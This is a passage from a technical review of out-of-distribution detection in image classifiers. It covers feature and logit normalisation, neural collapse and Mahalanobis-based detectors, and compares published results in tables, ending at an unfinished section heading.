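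The near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K combines gains on one dataset with losses on another. On NINCO, the AUROC rose from 80.0% with cross-entropy to 81.7% with LogitNorm and 83.2% with ELogitNorm. On SSB-hard, which consists of further ImageNet categories, it fell from 72.1% with cross-entropy to 67.5% with LogitNorm and 70.5% with ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm's small overall gain could also be partly due to extra training, because Ding and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet-1K network for 30 epochs, while the cross-entropy results appear to come from an existing pretrained network. In the ISH experiment, ordinary fine-tuning alone had improved near-OOD detection.

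Results for other scores follow a similar pattern. This table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, when ELogitNorm replaces cross-entropy on a ResNet-18.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +4.9 | +6.0 | −0.6 | +6.8 | −0.3 | +3.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | +1.9 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
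| ReAct | +5.2 | +6.4 | −2.7 | +4.7 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| SCALE | +9.7 | +10.5 | −2.1 | +3.5 | −4.0 | +1.2 |

According to the figures in the paper's supplement, ELogitNorm does not consistently improve all the tested scores for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, although it is described there as doing so on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-200 was 84.8%, from SCALE on the ordinary network.

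ELogitNorm did fix SCALE's failure on CIFAR-10, raising its near-OOD AUROC from 82.6% to 92.4%. All the scores in the table were within 0.6 points of each other on that test. The choice of post-hoc method seems to matter much less once training has produced a clear difference between ID and OOD features.

The familiarity hypothesis may explain the weak near-OOD results, since unknown objects with many familiar parts should still produce long vectors. This fits the T2FNorm experiment, where keeping the length reduced FPR95 least on CIFAR-100. But the hypothesis explains why the gain should be small, not why detection is sometimes worse than with cross-entropy.

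The contrast was larger when the ID data included corrupted and restyled images. In this full-spectrum test on ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm raised far-OOD AUROC from 66.1% to 73.6% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 54.4% to 52.3%, barely above chance.

### Effects on accuracy and calibration

Normalisation usually lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy with LogitNorm fell from 94.8% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. When Ding and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, LogitNorm lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. ELogitNorm lowered it by 0.6 points on both, and did not lower it on ImageNet-200. After 200 epochs, ELogitNorm's accuracy was within 0.1 points of cross-entropy's on the CIFAR datasets and 0.5 points higher on ImageNet-200. On a ResNet-18, T2FNorm was 0.2 points more accurate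 than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

The drawbacks can be greater when a network has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) combined LogitNorm with several methods for this kind of training. With many of them, detection improved but accuracy and forgetting worsened, although two methods, ER-ACE and DynamicER, showed only marginal changes.

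Calibration is separate from accuracy. In a well-calibrated classifier, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ding and colleagues computed this error for CIFAR-10 with three versions of each network's logits.

| Logits used | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
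| Raw | 3.3% | 58.7% | 26.7% |
| Divided by τ‖**z**‖ | 4.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Divided by D(**a**) | 23.3% | 52.3% | 1.8% |

Each network is best calibrated with the logits it used in training. ELogitNorm has the lowest calibration error in the table, but only when the logits are divided by D(**a**). Cross-entropy is far better with raw logits, and LogitNorm is slightly better with logits divided by τ‖**z**‖, so Ding and colleagues are wrong to state that ELogitNorm is best under every scaling.

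LogitNorm and ELogitNorm have large calibration errors with raw logits because of the same short vectors that help detection. A LogitNorm network classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its raw logits are so small that its average confidence is far lower. Wei and colleagues corrected this by dividing all the logits by a single constant, fitted on held-out ID images. This reduced LogitNorm's calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 67.0% to 0.4%, slightly below the 0.7% of cross-entropy after the same correction. A deployed system can therefore use the raw logits to decide whether to accept an image and the corrected logits to report its confidence.

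## Do tightly clustered features help or hurt detection?

Normalising features or logits during training changes both the length of a network's feature vectors and how each class is arranged in feature space. Even in ordinary networks, long training draws the features of each class into a tight cluster. Tight clusters leave more empty space where OOD features can fall, which should help a detector. But a network can also tighten its clusters by discarding all information irrelevant to the class, including information that would distinguish an OOD image. Experiments published since 2022 support both arguments.

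### Neural collapse and dimensional collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, in networks that they kept training after the training error had reached zero. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, list its four properties:

1. **Tight classes:** the features of each class gather at the class mean.
2. **Even spacing:** measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as large as possible.
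3. **Alignment:** the classifier's weights for a class point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. **Nearest mean:** the network assigns each image to the class with the closest mean.

In complete collapse, every image of a class has the same feature vector. With three classes, the class means could be at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees.

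Researchers usually measure the tightness of the classes with

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. A lower value means tighter classes. In the three-class picture, a standard deviation of 0.3 around each mean in both directions gives an NC1 of 0.12, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.013. The pseudo-inverse ignores any direction in which the class means do not differ. If the features also varied along a third axis, at right angles to the blades, NC1 would stay the same.

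Dimensional collapse concerns all directions, whether or not they separate the classes. It can be measured by the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of each direction's share of the total variance. Four directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

Complete neural collapse leaves variance in only C − 1 directions. For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, that is 9 of 512 directions, a severe dimensional collapse. For ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, it is 999 of 2,048, which is much milder. Dimensional collapse can also occur without neural collapse, for example if three classes lie along one line and overlap.

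Both kinds of collapse are related to redundancy. If three classes have collapsed completely, each unit takes one value per class. Suppose unit 1 outputs 1, 0, 0 for the three classes, unit 2 outputs 0, 1, 0, and unit 3 outputs 2, 1, 0. Unit 3 then equals twice unit 1 plus unit 2, so it adds no information, although the correlation between units 1 and 2 is only −0.5. In the same way, units 1 and 2 and a constant could predict every other unit. Tight classes cause this redundancy. Even spacing works against it by dividing the remaining variance equally among the C − 1 directions. Alignment and the nearest-mean rule concern the classifier, so they have no direct effect on redundancy.

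### Why tight classes might help

In the three-class picture, suppose a detector accepts an image if its features lie within a set radius of a class mean. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the radius must be 0.73 to accept 95% of ID images. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the radius can be 0.24, which makes the accepted area one-ninth as large. The detector would accept an OOD image at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest mean in the first case and reject it in the second.

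This argument works if the OOD image stays where it is while the classes tighten. If training shrinks the image's distance to the class mean by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.17, the detector still accepts it. Collapse therefore helps only if ID features contract more than OOD features.

Ben Ammar and colleagues found some evidence that OOD features do not simply align with the class means. As a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the average OOD feature vector became closer to perpendicular to those means. Their detector, NECO, uses this by finding the main directions of ID variation and measuring what share of a feature vector's length lies along them. For example, if the first coordinate is the only main direction, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, scores 3/5 = 0.6.

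With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 88.6%, compared with 76.4% for the energy score. On CIFAR-10 images, which are much closer to the training classes, NECO reached 70.3% and the energy score 75.3%. The theorem behind NECO concerns the average OOD feature vector, and the features of individual images from similar classes can still lie largely along the ID directions.

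*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) instead proposes a detector that measures how closely a feature vector, after subtracting the overall mean, aligns with the weights of the predicted class. The detector also uses the feature norm.

### Early collapse improves detection, up to a point

Before they proposed the feature norm as a detection score, Haas, Yolland and Rabus studied normalisation and collapse in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They divided each feature vector by its L2 norm during training and testing. Their detector fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and scored images by their density under these distributions. They used CIFAR-10 as ID data and images of house numbers as OOD data, and trained fifteen networks for each setting.

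ResNet-18s trained for 60 epochs with normalisation had a higher average AUROC than those trained for 350 epochs without it, and the worst of the fifteen networks scored 4.7 points higher. ResNet-50s trained for 100 epochs with normalisation averaged one point lower than those trained for 350 epochs without it, but their worst network scored 2.4 points higher. Nearly all the measures showed stronger collapse in the normalised networks, despite their shorter training.

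Normalisation might have improved detection in some other way, with collapse as a side effect. In networks without normalisation, collapse and AUROC were closely correlated (0.89 in absolute value) over the whole of training, but both increase as a network learns. Between epochs 150 and 350, the correlation disappeared.

A direct intervention provides better evidence. Haas and colleagues took the fifteen unnormalised ResNet-18 networks after 50 epochs and replaced cross-entropy with a loss built from the collapse measures. After two epochs, the average AUROC had risen by 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 points in a control group that continued with cross-entropy. But almost all the networks had passed their peak after seven epochs. The loss also changed tightness, spacing and alignment together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

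In the published version, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization* (2023), Haas, Yolland and Rabus looked into the decline. There were 10,000 ID test images, so they counted an image of a house number as a false positive if it had one of the 10,000 highest scores overall.

| Training | Extra epochs | Additional false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse loss | 20 | Over 500 |
| Cross-entropy with normalisation, from epoch 60 | 90 | 54 |
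| Cross-entropy without normalisation, from epoch 350 | 150 | At most 20 |

As the classes tightened further, more OOD images fell into the same clusters, the failure described in the three-class example. The effect was small under cross-entropy over these periods, but training with normalisation for 350 epochs significantly reduced detection performance.

Haas and colleagues were cautious about the cause, calling neural collapse one of several factors that shape the features. The amount of collapse in a given network did not predict its best AUROC. In their later paper on the feature norm, they describe the connection suggested by the earlier work as "not clear" and say their new method does not need neural collapse.

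### Collapsing late layers and spreading early ones

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) looked for a trade-off between detecting new classes and learning them. They measured transfer to new classes by keeping a network's features fixed and training a small classifier on them to recognise the classes of another dataset.

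They first compared the layers of a VGG17, an older convolutional network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better for detection (correlation 0.77) and worse for transfer (correlation −0.60). These correlations don't separate the effect of collapse from that of depth, because later layers are usually more collapsed but also contain more information about objects, which could itself improve detection.

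Their method uses different layers for the two goals. It takes features for transfer from the encoder, the main part of the network. It adds a two-layer projector after the encoder and uses the whole network for classification and detection.

Harun and colleagues add an entropy term to the loss to keep the encoder's features spread out. They scale each feature vector to length 1, find its distance to the nearest other vector in the training batch, and average the negative logarithms of these distances. The term falls from 2.3 to 0.7 as the distance to every nearest neighbour grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Two identical feature vectors would make it infinite, so the classes can't collapse completely. They also report that the term raises the rank of the encoder's features and makes them less dependent on each other, which directly reduces redundancy.

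The projector's weights stay fixed during training. For a layer of width D, they are based on the matrix

√(D/(D − 1)) × (I − **11**ᵀ/D),

where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a vector of ones. This matrix subtracts the average activation and rescales the result. For example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (1.22, −1.22, 0). The matrix does not itself pull the images of a class together. The encoder has to learn features that become tightly clustered after passing through the projector, whose output is then divided by its L2 norm.

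The next table compares this method with ordinary training. Detection uses the energy score, and all the figures are averages over eight OOD datasets.

| Network | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, collapse controlled | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, collapse controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.9% | 65.1% | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 69.7% | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% | 83.2% | 52.7% | 52.6% |

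Transfer and OOD detection both improved, while ID accuracy fell by less than one point. In the VGG17, the encoder was better at transfer, with an error of 41.9% compared with 66.4% for the projector. The projector was better at detection, with an FPR95 of 65.1% compared with 87.6% for the encoder.

The detection gains are probably smaller than they look, because the ordinary networks were unusually poor detectors. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score was no better than guessing on VGG17 and worse than guessing on ResNet-18. Part of the improvement may come from fixing whatever was wrong with those networks.

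Comparisons within the method are more informative. On VGG17, replacing the fixed projector with a trainable one raised the FPR95 from 65.1% to 74.0%, and removing L2 normalisation raised it to 68.9%. Both changes also made the classes less tight. The entropy term improved detection, lowering the FPR95 from 67.5% to 65.1%, even though it works against collapse in the encoder.

However, detection sometimes improved even when the classes became less tight. On the ViT-Tiny, the method lowered the FPR95 while NC1, which is higher for looser classes, rose from 2.47 to 2.75. Changing the projector of the VGG17 gave a similar result.

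| Projector | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Two layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Two layers, wider | 0.320 | 69.7% |

The best of the three detectors had the loosest classes but the most evenly spaced class means. The ViT-Tiny's spacing had improved as well, so spacing may matter more than tightness. But the one-layer projector had slightly better spacing than the wider one and a much higher FPR95, so spacing does not fully explain the results either.

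### What a classifier may discard

Suppose a network classifies tissue samples that are all stained the same colour. Colour does not help tell the classes apart, so training does not encourage the network to represent it. If two numbers describe each image, one for class and one for colour, the network can keep the first and drop the second. A tissue sample (1, 0) and a satellite image (1, 8) then produce the same feature, and no detector that uses only that feature can separate them.

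*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens when all the training images come from a single domain, such as one type of microscope. The paper tests eight datasets: two of tissue, and one each of satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. In six of them, the effective rank of the features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. Complete neural collapse with six classes would give a ratio of 5/6, or 0.83, so these networks kept little beyond the directions that separate the classes. The rock and waste datasets, whose classes are more varied, had effective ranks of about 62 and 13 times the number of classes.

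Yang and colleagues also derive limits on what detectors can do with such features. For the energy score, the limit on the difference between the average ID and OOD scores is roughly

‖W‖ε + ητ.

Here ε is the distance between ID and OOD features along the class directions, τ is the typical length of the feature component outside those directions, and η is how strongly the classifier responds to that component. With ‖W‖ = 1, ε = 0.1, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the averages can differ by only about 0.15. The formula explains why a detector fails if OOD images resemble ID images along the class directions, but that resemblance (a small ε) is an assumption.

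The measurements suggest that the missing information was still present but weaker. In 38 of 40 tests, OOD features had more energy outside the class directions than ID features did. The Mahalanobis detector, which gives extra weight to directions with little ID variation, also recognised other domains better than the energy score did, with an AUROC of 91.2% against 81.7% on a ResNet-50.

### Restoring directions with a teacher

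Yang and colleagues' remedy, Teacher-Guided Training, uses DINOv2, a vision model trained on varied images without class labels, as a fixed teacher. For each training image, they compute the teacher's features and remove the directions that separate the class means. If only the first axis separates the means, for example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). A small additional network then learns to predict this remainder from the features of the student, the network being trained, so the student has to represent more than the class. They discard the teacher and the additional network after training.

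The effective rank increased in 39 of 40 tests. On yoga poses it rose from 4.5 to 47.0, and on one of the tissue datasets from 5.2 to 12.1. The next table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets. "Same domain" means the unknown classes contain the same kind of image as the known ones, such as an unknown type of rock.

| Detector | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, with teacher | Same domain, ordinary | Same domain, with teacher |
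|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.7% | 85.4% | 72.9% | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.4% | 92.4% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Collapse-based detector | 83.7% | 90.0% | 70.4% | 74.8% |

The last row shows the detector from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. Although it was designed around neural collapse, it also improved when the features became less collapsed.

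With the Mahalanobis detector, the teacher alone reached 99.6% on other domains but only 62.3% within the same domain. It represents differences between domains very well but lacks the finer distinctions that the student learns from the class labels. However, supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, lowered the ResNet-50's Mahalanobis AUROC from 91.2% to 85.9% on other domains and from 72.4% to 60.2% within the same domain.

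These results fit the argument that collapse discards useful information, but besides raising the effective rank, the teacher passes on knowledge from a large and varied set of images, which could help even if the rank stayed the same. The benefit was much smaller when the student was itself a DINOv2 model, with Mahalanobis AUROC on other domains rising only from 91.4% to 92.0%. Harun and colleagues' entropy term would be a useful control because it spreads the features without adding outside knowledge.

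### Removing a loss that tightens the classes

CenterLoss is a training term that directly encourages tight classes by penalising the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, expected it to help a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, but got better results without it. The detector used features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and combined the distance with two other signals in a small "calibration" network. This second network was trained on ID images, house numbers and random noise.

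| OOD data | AUROC with CenterLoss | AUROC without CenterLoss | Used in calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.6% | 93.7% | Yes |
| Fifty classes from CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 90.8% | No |
| Random noise | 99.8% | 100.0% | Yes |
| Average | 93.7% | 94.8% | – |

The detector had learned what house numbers look like during calibration, although the test used different images of them. Only the CIFAR-100 result shows how it handles an unfamiliar kind of OOD data.

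The comparison also uses only one training run per column. When Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss five times, the average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, a wider spread than the 1.2-point difference in the table. The run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five, but Ray did not repeat it. The evidence is somewhat stronger for CIFAR-100, where the five runs averaged 89.3% with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

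Ray suggests that CenterLoss either leaves too little space between the classes or makes the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance unreliable. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that CenterLoss tripled the ratio of class separation to spread, from 2.5 to 7.5. The second is plausible, but Ray did not test it separately, for example by applying a nearest-neighbour detector to the same two networks.

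### Do these findings conflict?

Yang and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse harms detection, while Harun and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that collapse helps. The intervention experiment supports both readings, since the AUROC first rose and then fell. Its networks started from an early stage of training, when their classes were still loosely clustered. CenterLoss acted throughout training and may have tightened the classes beyond the point that is best for detection. Ray did not report NC1, so we cannot compare how tightly the classes clustered in the two experiments.

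Differences between layers explain part of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues got their best results by spreading the features in the encoder and collapsing them in the projector. Later layers cannot recover information that earlier ones have discarded, so it makes sense for the early layers to keep information beyond the class. The teacher model used by Yang and colleagues also adds information before the final classifier, but it acts on the same features that the detector uses.

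The effect of tight clustering also depends on the training data. To separate 100 varied ImageNet classes, a network needs up to 99 feature directions, some of which will probably also respond to unfamiliar objects. A network trained on six kinds of tissue needs only five, and all of them may describe differences between tissues. Equally tight clustering can therefore discard much more useful information in the tissue network.

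The choice of score explains less of the disagreement, although collapse might be expected to help the energy score, which depends only on the directions that the classifier uses, and to harm distance-based detectors. Yang and colleagues' method improved the average AUROC of all eight detectors they tested on the ResNet-50, including the energy score. Harun and colleagues also used the energy score, and found that more collapse in the last layers improved it.

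The kind of collapse may be the most important difference. NC1 measures only how tight the classes are along the directions that separate their means, while the effective rank includes every direction. A network could have tight, evenly spaced classes while its features still vary in other directions that help to reveal OOD images. Losing directions does not always prevent detection from improving. Ding and colleagues found dimensional collapse in LogitNorm networks, yet these networks detected far-OOD images much better than ordinary networks did. None of these studies varied class tightness and the number of directions independently in the same layer, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

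## When should a detector ignore the feature norm?

The energy score, the negative-aware norm and the scores used with T2FNorm all tend to rate inputs with longer feature vectors as more familiar. But detectors that measure distance from the training data often do better when they ignore length. The best-studied example is the Mahalanobis detector.

### How the Mahalanobis score works

Lee and colleagues brought this score to OOD detection in 2018. It has no settings to tune, and fitting it takes two steps:

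1. For each class c, average the features of its training images to get the class mean **μ**_c.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences.

For a test image with features **a**, the squared distance to class c is

d_c = (**a** − **μ**_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**_c).

The score is the negative of the smallest of these distances, so an image counts as familiar if it lies close to any one class. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in its direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but 16 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5.

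### How a short vector gets accepted

Suppose there are two features and two classes with five training images each. Four images of class A have the features (1, 0) and the fifth has (6, 0). Four images of class B have (0, 1) and the fifth has (0, 6). The class means are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the shared covariance gives each feature a variance of 2.

| Input | Features | Squared distance to nearest class |
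|---|---|---|
| ID, typical | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| ID, long | (6, 0) | 8 |
| OOD, short | (1, 1) | 1 |
| OOD, same direction but longer | (4, 4) | 10 |
| Zero vector | (0, 0) | 2 |

One ID image in five has a long feature vector, so a detector that accepts 95% of ID images needs a cut-off of at least 8. With a cut-off of 8, it rejects (4, 4) but accepts (1, 1), although both point midway between the classes. It also accepts the zero vector, which has no direction.

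The shared covariance contributes to the error because it averages the two classes' covariances. Class A never varies in the second feature, but class B does, so the detector accepts variation there for class A too. Differences in length within one class therefore make the detector more tolerant of sideways deviations from another.

Dividing every feature vector by its length moves all ten training images to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The OOD image with the short vector moves to (0.71, 0.71), a Euclidean distance of 0.77 from both points, and is now easy to recognise as OOD.

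### Real features vary too much in length

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* tests both assumptions on ImageNet models and finds that many violate them. The first assumption makes a prediction about length. For a normal distribution with mean **μ** and covariance Σ, the squared length of a vector averages

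trace(Σ) + ‖**μ**‖²,

and in a space with many dimensions it rarely strays far from this value. With 1,024 independent features, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, about 95% of vectors have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4.

In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, however, the average norm differs between classes, and the norms within classes have heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A ViT-B/16 trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned mixture of data augmentation and regularisation, comes close to the prediction. The next table compares the two models. The covariance mismatch is the average squared relative difference between the variance of one class and the shared variance, so 0.26 corresponds to a typical difference of about 51%.

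| | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16, augreg |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Covariance mismatch, raw features | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Covariance mismatch, normalised features | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FPR95 on NINCO, raw features | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| FPR95 on NINCO, normalised features | 31.3% | 35.7% |

SwinV2-B is a better classifier than the augreg model, but with raw features it was a much worse detector. The Mahalanobis++ method divides each feature vector by its L2 norm when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new images. This nearly halved SwinV2-B's FPR95. It also spread the wrongly rejected ID images over 728 classes instead of 634, which suggests that the shared covariance fit the individual classes more evenly. The augreg model had little to gain, and its FPR95 rose by 4.4 points.

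### Changing only the length of OOD features

Another experiment on SwinV2-B multiplied the features of every NINCO image by the same factor and left the ImageNet features unchanged. With a factor of 2, the raw Mahalanobis detector made no false positives. With a factor of about 0.5, it accepted every OOD image, and it still did so with a factor of 0, which turns every feature vector into the zero vector. The region this detector accepts therefore includes the origin, as in the two-dimensional example.

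This helps explain an odd weakness of the Mahalanobis score. NINCO also includes 17 sets of simple images, such as noise and plain colours, which any detector should reject. With raw features, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5 of these sets with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. With normalised features, its FPR95 was below 10% on all 17 sets for all three networks. Images with so little variation tend to produce small activations, which place them near the origin.

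### Results on 44 models

Across 44 ImageNet models, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 on the five OpenOOD test sets from 42.5% to 34.9%, and on NINCO alone from 53.8% to 42.9%. It improved the five-set average for 41 of the models. For one of them, a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, the average fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Excluding that model reduces the average gain only from 7.6 points to 6.6.

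The next table gives the FPR95 for several of these networks. "Augreg2" starts from the same pretrained network as augreg but was fine-tuned on ImageNet with a different learning rate and augmentation.

| Network | Near-OOD, raw | Near-OOD, normalised | Far-OOD, raw | Far-OOD, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 44.6% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
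| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% | 58.7% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 98.2% | 71.3% | 93.7% | 26.6% |

The three models with a worse average were the ordinary ResNet-50 and the base and large augreg ViTs. A few others barely changed, such as a small ViT trained with augreg on ImageNet alone, whose average went from 49.3% to 49.2%.

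The two ViT-B/16 networks show how much the last stage of training matters. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate than augreg, but its raw features vary far more in length and are far worse for detecting OOD images. Normalisation closes only part of the detection gap, so the change in training must have affected more than feature length.

For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, by contrast, normalisation made near-OOD detection much better but far-OOD detection worse. The feature norm apparently helped to detect images unlike the training classes but hindered detection of images that resemble them. The average over the five sets hides this difference.

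*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* independently compared raw and normalised Mahalanobis scores. On smaller datasets, normalisation helped in 93% of comparisons with a VGG-13 and 61% with fine-tuned ViTs, but it rarely made the score one of the best. On ImageNet, the normalised score was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the raw score was best in only 6%.

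### Removing only part of the length

A detector need not choose between keeping length and discarding it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replaced each feature vector **a** with

**a** / ‖**a**‖^β,

which has length ‖**a**‖^(1−β). Setting β to 0 keeps the raw features, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 16 become vectors of length 2 and 4, so the longer one is only twice as long. A β above 1 reverses the order of the lengths.

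The best β varied widely between models and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Janiak and colleagues chose β using only ID data, based on how many directions the features vary in locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Across twelve transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β. But full normalisation raised FPR95 for two ViTs pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, from 35.7% to 38.7% for one and from 25.3% to 28.2% for the other.

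Normalisation gained only 1.2 points here, compared with 7.6 in the study of 44 models, so the average benefit depends on which models a study includes. Tuning β added less than a further point, which makes full normalisation a reasonable default for a model that nobody has examined.

Directions also contain information that the nearest-class distance leaves out. An ID image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of these distances to the Mahalanobis++ score. For example, the variance is 12 for the distances (1, 9, 9, 9) and 1.7 for (6, 9, 9, 9). Kim and Yoon report that this improved on the other Mahalanobis detectors for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

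### Estimating density from normalised features

Length causes a related problem for detectors that estimate how common a feature vector is. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a normalising flow on the features of a fixed classifier. The "normalising" in the name refers to the normal distribution, not to dividing by a norm. A flow is an invertible network f that turns feature vectors into draws from a simple distribution with a known density q. The density of the original features is then

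p(**a**) = q(f(**a**)) × |det(∂f/∂**a**)|,

where the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around **a**. The detector rejects images with a low density.

Cook and colleagues point out that, ignoring the bias, a logit is the length of the feature vector times the logit of its direction. They interpret direction as the content of the image and length as the network's confidence. A very clear photograph of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, so a flow trained on raw features may give it a low density. The detector would then reject a familiar image, whereas in the Mahalanobis examples the detector accepts unfamiliar ones.

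| ID dataset and network | OOD data | AUROC, raw | AUROC, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | House numbers | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Textures | 87.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 49.8% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Places | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | Textures | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | iNaturalist | 89.3% | 92.2% |
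| ImageNet, Swin-T | Places | 79.6% | 77.0% |

Cook and colleagues emphasise the gains on far-OOD data (house numbers and textures). This fits the transformer Swin-T, where normalisation helped most on textures and slightly hurt on places. On the ResNets, however, the largest gains were on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, where the raw flow had done little or no better than chance. Even with normalisation, the ResNet-50 flow was competitive only on textures, where it scored 98.2% against ReAct's 90.4%. On iNaturalist, ReAct was far ahead, at 96.4%.

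Removing the feature norm improved detection on textures for this ResNet-50, but it worsened far-OOD detection for the ResNet-50 in the 44-model study. The two networks have different weights and detectors, so an operator cannot decide from the architecture alone whether to remove the norm.

### Are OOD features really shorter?

*Mahalanobis++* also challenges the usual view that OOD images have smaller feature norms. In a range of ImageNet models, with and without pretraining on larger datasets, natural OOD images from NINCO often had larger norms than ImageNet images, while noise images tended to have smaller ones. If the OOD norms are larger, a score that simply increases with the norm will rank OOD images above ImageNet images, and the assumption behind Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm fails. Such scores may need specially trained networks.

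There is some tension within the paper, because it attributes SwinV2-B's poor detection to the many OOD images with comparatively small norms. Both observations can hold if the norms are widely spread, since a typical OOD image may have a longer feature vector than a typical ID image while a large minority of OOD images have short vectors and go undetected.

In OpenOOD's widely used ResNet-50, by contrast, OOD images tend to have smaller norms than in-distribution images, at least by the L1 measure. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* reports that the L1 norm alone separates ImageNet from NINCO with an AUROC of 68.3%, and from iNaturalist with 90.9%.

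The paper attributes the gap to neural collapse, in which training spreads the class means as far apart in angle as possible. It argues that this requires ID features to lie far from the origin, while nothing pushes OOD features outwards. But neural collapse fixes only the angles and relative lengths of the class means measured from their common centre, not their overall scale or the position of the origin. The argument therefore makes a norm gap plausible but does not imply that every well-trained network has one.

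### Scoring direction and length separately

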